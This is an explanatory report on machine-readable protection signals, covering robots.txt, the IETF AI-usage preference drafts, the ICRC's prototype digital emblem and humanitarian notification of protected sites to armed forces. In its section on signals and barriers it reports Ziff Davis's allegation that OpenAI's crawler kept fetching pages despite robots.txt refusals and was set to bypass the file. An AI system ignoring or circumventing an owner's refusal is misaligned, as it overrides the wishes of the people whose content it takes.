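# Machine-readable protection signals and how AI systems honour, miss or ignore them

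## What a protection signal is and what it asks of a machine

A protection signal is a software-readable message in which someone declares a thing protected or refuses some use of it. Publishers put such messages on their websites to keep articles out of AI training. Aid agencies send them to armed forces to keep aircraft from bombing clinics. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that assists victims of war and promotes the law protecting them, is leading an effort to attach a protection signal to computer systems. In each case, someone who could do harm has to look for the message, believe it and hold back.

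Ziff Davis, an American company whose titles include Mashable, CNET and IGN, used robots.txt to try to keep OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, off its websites. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically and in bulk, and robots.txt is a text file at the root of a website that specifies which paths crawlers may fetch. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Ziff Davis alleges that GPTBot's activity on some of its sites spiked anyway, according to Courthouse News. The December 2025 rulings on this point decided only what the legal consequences would be if the allegation were true.

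An aid organisation that runs a clinic in a war zone may send the clinic's coordinates to the air force bombing the district. This is humanitarian notification, or deconfliction, which means telling warring parties where aid and medical work is going on so that they do not attack it. The organisation hopes the air force will add the coordinates to its no-strike list, a database of places its forces may not attack, and that whoever plans the next raid will check the list.

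*IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, by two ICRC advisers, D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), describes the project's aim as a simple marker, recognisable anywhere, for protected medical and humanitarian systems online. Rodenhäuser, Gisel and colleagues imagined how such an emblem might work in a 2021 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. In their scenario, a state builds self-spreading malware to attack its enemy's military supply software. Its cyber unit finds the same software on hospital systems that carry a digital counterpart of the red cross, and the commander has the malware team reprogram it to leave them alone. No hospital can use a digital emblem yet. In July 2026 the ICRC's director-general, Pierre Krähenbühl, said in Geneva that there was no recognised emblem, only a prototype. It still had to be tested and standardised, according to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation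 d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026).

The publisher, the aid organisation and the hospital are marked parties because their site, building or system carries the signal. The recipient is the machine that should read the signal and act on it, or the organisation running that machine. Discovery means finding out whether a given thing carries a signal. Validation means checking that a signal is authentic and that its issuer meant it for the thing it appears on. Binding is the link between a signal and the one thing it protects. An authentic signal can be in the wrong place, like a genuine ambulance permit on the windscreen of a lorry. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, therefore says that any validation procedure must establish that the issuer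 made the emblem for that particular asset.

### From publication to restraint

Rodenhäuser and colleagues also tell a story in which planners mistake a hospital for a military warehouse. Two F-15s are about to bomb it when one of the pilots notices a large red cross on the roof and aborts the attack. Someone had published a signal, and within seconds she found it, understood it, judged it genuine and acted on it, without thinking of these as separate steps. People who build machines have to provide for each step.

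The pilot saw the cross without looking for it, but a program finds a signal only if it requests it, so it needs an agreed place to look. For robots.txt, that place is a file of exactly that name at the top level of the site. For emblems, the working group's charter, IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, provides for a first method based on the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses.

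A signal can be understood only if sender and recipient agree on what it means. Armies had medical symbols before 1863, including white flags, white armbands and the caduceus, but D'Cunha (2024), in *Conceive, standardize, integrate*, notes that few people knew them and fewer respected them. D'Cunha argues by analogy that stop signs would soon mean nothing in a country where no law obliged drivers to stop, anyone could put up a sign anywhere, and driving instructors never mentioned them. Software needs a signal's meaning defined more exactly than a driver does, and Fainchtein and colleagues require the designers of each type of emblem to state how finding and validating it should affect the recipient's behaviour.

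How much proof of authenticity a recipient wants depends on how much harm a false signal could do. Robots.txt is unsigned, but a crawler trusts it because it comes from the site's own server, and a false refusal means the crawler's operator misses some pages. A false hospital marking, however, could shield an arms depot. Fainchtein and colleagues reason that because armed forces intend to attack whatever the law does not protect, they will heed emblems only if they are confident that their targets cannot fake them and that checking will not warn a target of an attack.

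The last step is a decision, and with machines, someone often makes it long in advance. In the malware story, the commander also orders a review of procedures so that in future no system with an emblem can trigger a weapon's harmful effects. The signal works only if all five steps succeed. If each succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the signal would work only about 59% of the time.

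### Signals and barriers

A protection signal only informs its reader, who must choose to comply, whereas a barrier such as a password or a firewall stops people whether or not they agree with it. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster et al., 2022), the formal standard for robots.txt, states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advises site owners who want to control access to use a proper security measure, such as a login.

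Part of the Ziff Davis lawsuit depended on this distinction. American copyright law forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. A measure qualifies if, in its ordinary operation, a visitor needs some information, process or treatment authorised by the owner to get in. A password clearly qualifies. On 15 December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein held that robots.txt does not, and compared it to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. Ziff Davis then made fuller allegations that reputable companies set their bots to comply by default and that OpenAI had reconfigured its own to bypass the file. Three days later Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to let the publisher amend its complaint. Even by the publisher's account, robots.txt keeps a bot out only if the bot's maker has set it to read the file and comply.

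This description of the technology is hard to fault, and it applies well beyond the web. D'Cunha and Vignati write that the digital emblem is not a cybersecurity tool, just as painted emblems are not shields. A hospital with an emblem on its server would still need a firewall.

Signals are still useful, partly because the marked party cannot build a barrier that would stop every recipient. A clinic, for example, cannot keep out a bomb. A signal can also show a well-meaning attacker that he is making a mistake, which a barrier does not do. The pilot in the story needed only to learn what the building was.

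### Preferences and protected status

A recipient that has found, understood and believed a signal may still owe the marked party nothing if the signal is a website's refusal of AI training. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) is a draft of common terms for preference statements, which allow or disallow a kind of use in machine-readable form. A related proposal, IETF's *AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions* (2026), acknowledges that the specification provides no enforcement, so the consequences of ignoring a preference may vary by jurisdiction. The matter is unsettled in the United States. For *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, the law professor Goldman searched a database of American cases and found only 17 that mention robots.txt or robot exclusion. Stein's rulings interpret one copyright provision and leave other legal theories, such as trespass,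 open.

A red cross on a hospital roof is a different sort of message, because the duty to protect the hospital exists before anyone paints the cross. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, obliges warring parties to respect and protect the wounded and sick and the people, buildings and vehicles that care for them. Respecting a hospital means not attacking it or interfering with its work, while protecting it requires active steps. This specific protection covers facilities that serve only medical purposes and belong to a party to the conflict or have its recognition and authorisation. A flat where volunteers treat the wounded during a battle falls outside that definition, but it still has the general protection of a civilian object, according to Chatham House, the London policy institute.

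Specific protection is "not absolute immunity", according to the same institute's full report on medical care in war (Chatham House, 2026). A hospital can lose it if someone uses the place, outside its humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, the other side must issue a warning and give time for the misuse to stop, and may strike only as a last resort, according to *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals* (Rao and Breitegger, 2025).

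These duties extend to computers. D'Cunha and Vignati say it is a violation to delete or encrypt patient data, interfere with medical equipment or compromise the ICRC's databases. They acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about whether data is an "object" in the legal sense, and that some states deny that merely disabling a system is an attack. They argue that neither dispute matters much for hospitals, because the duty to respect and protect them covers more than attacks.

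The emblem makes this protection visible but adds nothing to it. The treaty rules on identification "do not in and of themselves establish the right to protection" (*Annex I to the Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions*, UK Treaty Series, 1996). Marking is also optional, and an unmarked hospital keeps its protection. Armies sometimes leave field hospitals unmarked because a large red cross would give away camouflaged units nearby.

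A machine therefore cannot treat the absence of a signal the same way everywhere. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may fetch a page if no rule matches it. A targeting system built on that logic would treat every unmarked clinic as open to attack, which is a serious legal error. A programmer could easily build in this error by accident, because a database lookup returns "listed" or "not listed" and the programmer must decide what "not listed" means. A signal can also outlast the protection it indicates, as when an ambulance that carries weapons has lost its protection but still displays its emblem.

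### Earlier signals for instruments

Armed forces had to read protective signs through instruments long before concerns about AI arose. According to D'Cunha and Vignati, the ICRC had concluded by the 1970s that a visual emblem alone could no longer provide effective protection. States addressed this in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its technical annex, *Annex I (to the Protocol I)* (1977), established optional "distinctive signals" for medical units and transports.

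One signal is a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, at sixty to one hundred flashes a minute. The annex defines the recommended blue by three boundary lines on the standard chart of colours, where x and y are a colour's coordinates: y = 0.065 + 0.805x towards green, y = 0.400 − x towards white, and x = 0.133 + 0.600y towards purple. Another is a radio message in English that opens with a reserved priority signal and gives the medical transport's call sign, position, number and type of vehicles, route and expected times. The annex also allowed warring parties to reserve a code in secondary surveillance radar, in which a radar station sends a signal to an aircraft and its transponder replies.

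The revised annex, in force since 1 March 1994, went further by providing that medical ships may identify themselves to submarines by underwater sound, with the letters YYY in Morse code ahead of the call sign. The red of a painted emblem should go on top of black primer, which helps infrared instruments detect it. The competent authorities should assign each medical transport its own transponder code and notify all the parties to the conflict of it. That last rule already covers discovery, binding and notification. The revision also invites states to agree on new signals that take full advantage of technology, which might one day allow for a digital emblem. Sweden rejected the new wording on lights and radio, partly because its experts had seen blue glass domes, hot inside and freezing outside, shatter in field tests.

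Robots.txt also dates from 1994. Illyes recounts in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* that Martijn Koster proposed it after crawlers overwhelmed his website. It was an informal convention for more than twenty years before the IETF published it as a proposed standard in 2022.

The signals in use or in preparation today fall into three families.

| Family | Who issues it | Who should read it | Authentication | Legal force |
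|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web opt-outs (robots.txt, preference statements) | Website owners and publishers | Crawlers and the companies running them | None built into robots.txt; trust rests on the file's place on the site | Varies by country; largely unsettled in the United States |
| Humanitarian notification | Aid and medical organisations | Armed forces and their targeting databases | Depends on the channel and on checks by the receiving force | Creates no protection; informs the force of a site that IHL already protects |
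| Digital emblem (prototype) | Medical and humanitarian organisations with authority to bear an emblem | Military cyber units, and any other attackers who choose to look | Required by the draft standard | No treaty recognises it yet; the protection it would show already binds |

### How signals fail

Recipients may never find the signal. An emblem that depends on a domain name cannot mark a hospital device that has none, as Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge. Notification also fails when the office that receives a protected site's coordinates does not pass them on to the people choosing targets.

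A signal can also be out of date. If the clinic moves and nobody corrects the list, the air force spares the empty building but doesn't know where the clinic is now. Web standards allow a milder form of this, since a crawler may keep using an old copy of a site's robots.txt when the file has been unreachable for a long time, such as 30 days.

Forgery and faulty binding both mislead a recipient, but they call for different checks. A forged signal comes from someone with no right to issue it, so checking the sender's identity would catch it. That check would miss a faulty binding, in which an authentic signal is attached to the wrong thing. For example, an aid worker might mistype a coordinate, so that the no-strike list covers the house next door to the intended site.

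A recipient may also understand the signal and ignore it, as Ziff Davis accuses OpenAI of doing. Outsiders can find this hard to distinguish from a failure to find the signal. For emblems, the difficulty is partly deliberate, because Fainchtein and colleagues want military users to be able to check an emblem without the marked party noticing. They recognise that this is incompatible with proving that an attacker fetched or verified the emblem, which they distinguish from proving that it was available at the time of the attack.

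A hostile reader can use a protection signal to pick targets. Koster et al. warn that listing a path in robots.txt makes it public. Rodenhäuser and colleagues raise the same worry about digital emblems, which might give malicious actors a list of soft targets. Painted emblems have already been used this way. Chatham House reports that, after a series of Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and personnel, Danish forces in Afghanistan recommended that medical personnel not display the emblem. Fainchtein and colleagues therefore require that the issuer of a digital emblem be able to remove it without leaving a trace that it was ever there.

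## Marking a website with robots.txt and AI preference statements

The rules in robots.txt cover only what a crawler may fetch. Since 2025 an IETF working group called AI Preferences has been trying to add preference statements to the file, so that owners can also state how they want a page used after a crawler fetches it.

### How a crawler reads robots.txt

The standard by Koster et al. divides a robots.txt file into groups. Each group begins with the names of one or more crawlers, then lists rules that allow or disallow paths. A path is the part of a web address after the site's name, such as /recipes/soup. A crawler looks for the name its operator has given it and follows the rules in that group. If several groups carry the same name, the crawler merges them. A group with an asterisk in place of a name applies to crawlers that have no group of their own.

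Suppose two invented crawlers visit a cooking site that publishes the following file. FindBot works for a search engine, and TrainBot collects text for AI training.

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
Allow: /members/help/

User-agent: TrainBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

No group names FindBot, so it follows the group with the asterisk. No rule there matches /recipes/soup, so FindBot may fetch it. Two rules match /members/help/login. The crawler must use the more specific rule, the one that matches more bytes. "/members/help/" is 14 bytes long and "/members/" is 9, so FindBot may fetch the page. If an allow rule and a disallow rule tie, the crawler should follow the allow rule.

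TrainBot follows the second group. "Disallow: /" matches every path on the site, but the longest matching rule takes precedence, so "/press/" (7 bytes) overrides "/" (1 byte) in that directory.

| Path | FindBot | TrainBot |
|---|---|---|
| /recipes/soup | May fetch | May not fetch |
| /members/list | May not fetch | May not fetch |
| /members/help/login | May fetch | May not fetch |
| /press/2026 | May fetch | May fetch |

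TrainBot never applies the first group, and owners can easily overlook this. If the cooking site replaced TrainBot's two rules with "Disallow: /recipes/", TrainBot could start fetching the members' pages, because the rule that covers them is in a group meant for other crawlers.

Matching is also literal. The standard's example of the longest-match rule calls a file disallowed.gif in one place and disallow.gif in another, an error that a reader reported in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*. With the misspelt address, the disallow rule no longer matches but a shorter allow rule does, so a crawler would treat the file as allowed when the example meant to disallow it.

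If a crawler requests robots.txt and the server answers with an error code from 400 to 499, the file counts as unavailable and the crawler may fetch anything on the site. Codes from 500 to 599 mean that the server itself has failed, and the crawler must then treat the whole site as off limits. This distinction is sensible because a site without the file has refused nothing, while a site with a failed server may have restrictions that the crawler cannot see. But the lower range includes code 403, which means "forbidden", so under the standard a server that refuses to hand over robots.txt leaves the rest of the site open to crawlers.

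Crawlers may keep a copy of robots.txt, normally for no more than 24 hours, so a new refusal can take a day to reach them. If some lines are garbled, crawlers must still follow the lines they can read.

### Why robots.txt does not fit AI

A company that has fetched a page once can put it in a search index, train a model on it and quote it in a chatbot's answer. A disallow rule cannot separate these uses. An owner who wants a page to appear in search results but not in training data depends on the company running a separately named crawler for each purpose. If the company uses one crawler for both, the owner has to allow both uses or block the crawler entirely. IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated account of a March meeting of the working group, records concern about the power search engines would have if they required sites to consent to AI training in order to be indexed.

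The owner also has to know what each crawler is called. Operators choose the names, and new ones can appear at any time. Rules under the asterisk apply to every crawler without its own group, including search engines, web archives and crawlers the owner has never heard of. So the owner can either disallow unwelcome crawlers by name, which misses new ones, or disallow every crawler except the welcome ones they name.

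Copies are even harder to handle, because a site's robots.txt covers only that site. If a magazine republishes the cooking site's soup recipe, a crawler visiting the magazine reads the magazine's robots.txt, whatever the original author wanted. Many people who publish online have no robots.txt of their own because a platform runs the server. One small operator pointed out at the working group's November 2025 meeting that somebody else expresses preferences on these people's behalf, according to the minutes published by the IETF.

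Statements about use deal directly with the first of these problems. They ease the second, because an owner can tell every crawler not to use the site for training without shutting out search engines. The form the IETF is now drafting does little about copies.

### The vocabulary

The working group grew out of concerns that the Internet Architecture Board, a senior committee of the IETF, discussed at a workshop in September 2024. IAB (2026) published the workshop report in May 2026, long after drafting had begun. The group's charter, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, covers a vocabulary, ways of attaching it to content, and a method of reconciling conflicting statements. It excludes technical enforcement, crawler authentication, preference registries and the auditing of AI training. Keller and Thomson accordingly state in their draft that preferences "are not a security mechanism".

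Their August 2026 version had two categories of use, labelled train-ai and search. The newest version, from September, has a third, ai-use.

The train-ai category covers using a file to change the parameters of a generative AI model, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It excludes models used only for other tasks, such as filtering spam, even if they could generate text.

The ai-use category covers feeding a file to a generative model as input, unless the user provided the file directly. It mainly targets retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. This does not change the model's parameters, so it is not training.

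Search means an application that mainly selects items and directs people to them. Each result must link to the item's source, and any excerpts must help people judge whether the item is relevant. Excerpts can be translated or spoken, but summaries don't count as excerpts.

The search category takes precedence over the other two, so permission for search includes permission to train AI models on the page, provided that the models and their outputs are used only in the search application. An owner who writes "train-ai=n, search=y" refuses to let a chatbot's developer train on the recipes but still allows a search engine to train a ranking model on them.

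For each category, the owner writes y, writes n or leaves it out. The recipient reads the statement and classes each use as allowed, disallowed or unknown. If there is no statement, every use is unknown. Keller and Thomson take no position on what a recipient should do in that case.

Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, objected to this in a September 2025 email, which Nottingham (2025), the group's co-chair, split into eight issues for discussion. Rescorla asked how "unknown" differed from "allowed", since a recipient eventually has to use the page or not. The recipient does have to choose, but "unknown" still records that the owner never answered. The distinction is useful in a vocabulary meant for many countries, because silence permits a use where the law allows it until the owner objects, but not where the law requires permission first.

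### Attaching a statement to a page

*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) proposes two ways to deliver these statements. One is to use headers, the lines of information about the content that open a server's reply when a browser or crawler requests a page over HTTP, the web's request protocol. The site owner can have the server add the header "Content-Usage: train-ai=n", which applies to whatever that reply contains, so a site can send one preference with its photographs and another with its articles.

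The alternative is to add Content-Usage lines to robots.txt, with or without a path. The first group in the cooking site's file might become:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
Allow: /members/help/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
```

FindBot first checks whether it may fetch a page. If it may, it then checks which preference applies, again using the longest matching path. It may fetch /recipes/soup, but the owner disallows training on it. It may fetch /press/2026, and the owner allows training on it. It is not allowed to fetch /members/list, so no preference applies to that page.

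TrainBot may fetch the press pages, but its group has no Content-Usage line and it ignores the group with the asterisk, so the owner's preference about training on those pages is unknown. The owner probably meant to allow it. If the owner had instead let TrainBot fetch the recipes and relied on the asterisk group's refusal of training, that refusal would not have applied to TrainBot, the crawler for which it was most needed.

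Under this scheme, preferences apply only to pages that a crawler may fetch, so a site that bars TrainBot from its recipes has expressed no preference to TrainBot about training on them. This makes no difference as long as TrainBot does not fetch them. But if TrainBot's operator buys the same recipes in a ready-made dataset, the site's robots.txt contains no preference against training on them.

A preference statement is not retroactive. The crawler applies the robots.txt that is current when it fetches a page. If the owner changes the file, the new preference takes effect only after the crawler has read the new version and then fetched the page again. Adding "train-ai=n" today does not change the status of anything crawlers collected last year.

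Illyes and Thomson also allow people to send preferences to a website when they upload content. Someone who uploads a photograph could send a Content-Usage header with it, and the platform could repeat that header whenever it serves the photograph. This would help people who do not run their own servers, but each platform would have to add the feature and decide to use it.

### Conflicting and malformed statements

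A recipient may find more than one statement about the same page. The owner may have put one in robots.txt and another in a header, or a photographer and a newspaper may disagree about a picture. Unless the conflict can be settled another way, Keller and Thomson have the recipient consider each use separately. If any statement disallows the use, the result is disallowed. Otherwise, if any statement allows it, the result is allowed. If none mentions it, the result is unknown.

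Suppose one source supplies "train-ai=y, search=n" and another supplies "train-ai=n":

| Use | First source | Second source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| train-ai | Allowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| search | Disallowed | Unknown | Disallowed |
| ai-use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The first source disallows search and the second doesn't mention it, so search remains disallowed. The combined result disallows both train-ai and search, which is stricter than either source alone. Anyone who can attach a statement to a page can block a use of it, and attaching a permission doesn't remove the block. However, Keller and Thomson expect an agreement that explicitly permits a use to prevail over a machine-readable refusal.

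Illyes and Thomson point out that conflicts between rules with the same path are now resolved in opposite ways within a single robots.txt file. If an allow rule conflicts with a disallow rule, the crawler may fetch the page, but if two Content-Usage lines disagree, the refusal applies.

Typing mistakes push the other way, towards "unknown". A recipient accepts only a bare lower-case y or n as a value:

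| What the owner writes | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| train-ai=n | Training disallowed | Valid |
| train-ai=no | Training unknown | The value is neither y nor n |
| train-ai="n" | Training unknown | Quotation marks turn the value into a different data type |
| train-ai=n, train-ai=maybe | Training unknown | The last value replaces the earlier one |
| Train-AI=n, search=n | Everything unknown | Capital letters in a label make the whole statement unreadable |

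The draft does not count these as errors, so the recipient has no reason to report them, and an owner who wrote "no" may still believe the refusal works. Ignoring unfamiliar text lets the IETF add labels later without breaking older software. But it also means that a badly written refusal has the same effect as none, and a recipient that treats "unknown" as permission will go ahead. Crawlers have to be more cautious with robots.txt itself, because if the server fails when they request the file, they must treat the whole site as closed to them.

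### Why the vocabulary is still a draft

The group's early drafts sorted uses by technique. In July 2025 the broadest category, automated processing, contained AI training, AI use and search, and AI training included generative AI training. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), an update from the organisation where Keller works, describes an argument over the AI use category that neither side could win. Supporters said that publishers wanted control over what AI systems did with their pages and expected such uses to be central to new business models. Opponents replied that, as AI spread, the category would give site owners a say over almost any interaction with a page, including interactions by people who rely on accessibility tools.

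The opponents also doubted that preferences would stay voluntary. They cited the European Union's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, which requires compliance with robots.txt. Open Future thought this concern was overstated because the requirement covers only training, and took that limit as evidence that regulators can refer to a technical standard narrowly. In August 2025 the chairs told the editors to take AI use out.

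On 4 September the chairs opened a last call, the final review in which participants support or oppose publication. Rescorla emailed a fundamental objection to the draft, using the example of an AI system that trains on only a small part of a collection and looks up the rest when someone asks a question. The result for the website is the same as with ordinary training, since the system uses its content to produce new content, but under the draft most of that content would never count as training data. Rescorla proposed sorting uses by their effect on the site, from indexing, which directs readers to it, to substitution, which gives them a reason not to visit.

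The chairs accepted much of this. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) concedes that AI is a technique, not a purpose, so a preference about AI in general is like a preference about whether programmers may use Python. The group drew up new categories at a meeting in Zürich: producing foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), AI output, and search.

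Those did not last either. According to the IETF minutes from November, participants disagreed about what counted as output, and several objected to treating search as a kind of AI output. One participant doubted that anyone could test whether a system had respected a preference about output, except in very specific circumstances. This difficulty affects every preference about use. Website owners can more easily test whether a crawler requested a page, because the request reaches their server. By then the chairs had moved the target date from September 2025 to August 2026, and even that date was "still in question", according to the minutes.

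The editors, Keller and Thomson, cut the December version back to foundation model production and search, and in March 2026 the chairs were calling for a "minimum viable product". Pressure for something wider returned within weeks. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record complaints that crawling for AI answers was replacing search traffic and that garbled results, such as "Frankenstein recipes", could damage small publishers' reputations. One participant countered that controlling how people use information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. The September 2026 version partly met the publishers' demands by restoring ai-use, now limited to generative models.

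That change answers part of Rescorla's objection. The imaginary system that looks up most of its material would now fall under ai-use, so an owner could refuse it. The vocabulary is now closer to being based on purposes, but an owner who wants to prevent a substitute would still have to refuse both train-ai and ai-use, and would give up some harmless uses as a result.

The definition of training has also changed. Participants at the April meeting strongly preferred a broad definition that covered AI models in general. Some feared that a narrow one would allow a bait-and-switch, in which a developer trains a model for some other task and later has it generate text. The September definition is still narrow, but one passage partly addresses this worry by requiring developers who distribute a model to pass on the preferences attached to its training material. The group has not decided whether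 to keep that passage.

Participants also argued over whether to list reasons for ignoring a preference. The December version listed several, including research, preservation and accessibility. Supporters said that libraries and universities needed the reassurance because they tend to avoid risk. Rescorla had warned that readers would consider any unlisted reason less valid, and others said that writing exceptions exceeded the group's mandate. The current version has no such list.

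According to its opening note, the contents do not reflect the group's consensus "in whole or part". The August 2026 target has passed. Messages on the IETF mailing list up to 6 November mention an October meeting, preparations for another in San Francisco and a poll about one in February 2027, but no new last call. Participants were still debating what it means for a user to provide a file directly. If pasting a link into a chatbot counts, ai-use does not cover the linked page, so a publisher's refusal does not apply to it.

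### Other formats

Owners who do not want to wait for the IETF can choose from several formats. One is Content Signals, from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for many websites. It adds a line to robots.txt that covers search, AI input and AI training. Romm (2025) proposed these three categories to the IETF group in *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals*. The two notations are easy to confuse, because a refusal of training is "ai-train=no" in Content Signals and "train-ai=n" in the IETF draft. An owner who pasted the Cloudflare wording into a Content-Usage line would state no preference, because recipients ignore unknown labels.

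Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is for owners who would allow some uses under certain conditions. It points crawlers to a machine-readable licence, whose terms can include payment or credit. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) is narrower and follows European copyright law, which lets rights holders reserve text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Owners declare whether they reserve those rights and can link to a policy that explains how to get permission.

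Unlike the website formats, a mark embedded in a media file stays with the file when someone copies it to another site, unless software strips the mark out. Illyes and Thomson expect embedding to be effective for this reason. The International Press Telecommunications Council and the PLUS Coalition maintain fields for such marks in photographs, and the Creator Assertions Working Group has a comparable system. However, each type of file needs its own method, and plain text has no standard place for a mark. A registry that stores preferences against some identifier for the work might fill the gap, but the IETF group's charter doesn't allow it to set one up.

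| Format | What it covers | Does it travel with a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which crawlers may fetch which paths | No |
| IETF preference statement (draft) | Generative AI training, AI use, search | No |
| Content Signals | AI training, AI input, search | No |
| RSL | Licence terms for different uses, including payment | Not when it sits on the website |
| TDMRep | Reservation of text and data mining rights | Not when it sits on the website |
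| Embedded marks | Depends on the format; some cover AI training and later use by a trained model | Yes, unless someone strips the mark |

A format that can express detailed preferences is of little use if crawlers don't read it. A recipient processes only the formats that its engineers have built in, and as Keller and Thomson put it, will "remain ignorant" of a preference in any other. Robots.txt has the clearest audience, since the European code asks developers to comply with it when they train general-purpose models. Lumar, a company that sells website-auditing software, lists the IETF statements as having no deployments beyond the authors' own demonstrations. It is less clear which AI developers, if any, act on Content Signals, RSL or TDMRep, and the number of websites that publish a format does not show how many crawlers read it.

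For now, the cautious choice is to use several formats at once, with robots.txt as the base, but they may become inconsistent over time. An owner might refuse training in robots.txt, offer it for a fee through RSL and leave an old permission embedded in the site's photographs. Under the IETF's rule for conflicts, the refusal would prevail, but only with a recipient that reads all three and has adopted that rule.

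## Notifying armed forces of hospitals, aid sites and convoys

Unlike a website owner, who posts robots.txt for any crawler, an aid organisation near a front line has to send its signal to the particular armed forces that might bomb it, and update it as staff and lorries move. Armies first used the word deconfliction for keeping their own units and allies from firing on one another. Aid workers took up the practice piecemeal in the early 2000s, and it became more formal after the NATO-led intervention in Libya in 2011. Bebbington, Fang-Horvath and colleagues (2022), in *Reviewing Guidance and Perspectives on Humanitarian Notification Systems for Deconfliction*, count 13 systems in 11 conflicts since then. The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) set up ten, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) three.

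### Deciding whether to notify

IHL does not require an aid organisation to notify anyone. In wars between states only, Additional Protocol I invites the warring parties to tell each other where their fixed medical units are. The invitation does not cover food warehouses or aid convoys. *Deconfliction*, an entry in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), distinguishes this invitation from the broader lists that aid agencies now send.

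The attacker has the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A notice makes this easier, but Chatham House stresses that failing to give notice of a site has no legal consequences. Officials of the Saudi-led coalition nevertheless tried to justify a 2022 strike on a detention facility in Yemen by saying they had received no notice of the facility through OCHA or the ICRC.

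Whether to notify depends mainly on who will receive the information. A notice is most useful to a force that fights from the air and knows little about the ground, provided it wants to avoid protected sites. Some medical organisations stayed out of the Syrian system because they feared the recipients would use the list to choose targets. For the same reason, some hospitals that MSF supports have refused to let it share their coordinates. In Yemen the UN decided against a notification system with the Houthis, the armed group that controls the capital, partly because it feared they would use notices of movements to obstruct aid.

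Aid professionals consulted by Bebbington and colleagues said organisations also face pressure to take part, because donors and lawyers increasingly expect them to show that they did what they reasonably could to keep their staff safe. The professionals disagreed about whether to tell patients that a clinic is on a list, since some patients might then stay away. The study drew on 17 interviews and on focus groups with 29 people. Few participants were soldiers, so it is a better guide to how senders see these systems than to what happens inside an army.

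### What a notice contains

For a fixed site, the essential information is its GPS coordinates, which the organisation emails or enters on a shared platform. *Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict* (Lewis, 2022), a paper for the American research organisation CNA, recommends that the military's entry also include the site's function and a contact. The force can then check a suspected change of use, or give the required warning before it attacks a hospital that has lost its protection.

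A notice of a movement needs more detail. In Gaza, World Central Kitchen (WCK), an American charity that provides meals in emergencies, used an agreed template. Each notice listed the organisation, the task, the specific vehicles, the planned route, and the names and photographs of the people travelling.

OCHA's systems have differed widely in what they accept. The long-standing arrangements in Gaza covered only places run by a humanitarian partner that was confident they were used exclusively for humanitarian purposes. Temporary sites, such as food distribution points, came off the list when the work finished. The list for Yemen grew to more than 28,000 entries, including cement factories. Restaurants, hotels and supermarkets were sometimes listed temporarily when UN staff visited them.

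Chatham House doubts that any armed force can make real use of a list with tens of thousands of entries. It says nobody shortens the lists because UN officials do not want to be the ones who removed a building from a list before a missile hit it, and because some armed forces like to cite a list's length as evidence of careful targeting, whether or not they consult it.

Removing an entry can also reveal military information. Suppose fighters seize a listed warehouse and store weapons in it. If the aid organisation leaves the warehouse on the list, others may accuse it of shielding a military target. If it deletes the entry, the other side learns that something has changed there, and giving away such intelligence compromises the organisation's neutrality. Some systems avoid this by revising the whole list at regular intervals without giving reasons, so that one deletion does not stand out.

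### What a wrong digit does

Coordinates give a place's latitude and longitude in degrees. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so each step in the third decimal place is about 111 metres and each step in the fifth is about 1.1 metres. The length of a degree of longitude shrinks towards the poles in proportion to the cosine of the latitude. In Gaza, at about 31.4° north, a degree of longitude is 111 × cos 31.4°, or about 95 kilometres.

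| Position of the wrong digit | Off by one, north–south | Off by one, east–west in Gaza | Off by nine, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third decimal place | 111 m | 95 m | 1,000 m |
| Fourth decimal place | 11 m | 9.5 m | 100 m |
| Fifth decimal place | 1.1 m | 0.95 m | 10 m |

If a clinic is at latitude 31.42500 and an aid worker types 31.42800, the listed point moves about 330 metres north, and the list protects some other building instead of the clinic. A typing mistake in the fifth decimal place would probably leave the point on the clinic or just outside its wall. But even a perfectly accurate point does not show how large a site is. If a hospital's entry marks its front gate, a ward 200 metres away is further from the listed point than it would be from a point at the ward with a latitude wrong by 0.001 degrees, or about 110 metres.

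Format mistakes can cause much larger errors. The clinic's latitude of 31.425° is 31° 25′ 30″ in degrees, minutes and seconds (31 + 25/60 + 30/3600). Someone who copies those digits as decimals gets 31.2530, which is about 19 kilometres too far south, nearly half the length of the Gaza Strip. A simple check might miss the error, because the point may still be on land and in the right territory. Swapping latitude and longitude is easier to catch, because it puts a clinic in Gaza in the sea southwest of Cyprus.

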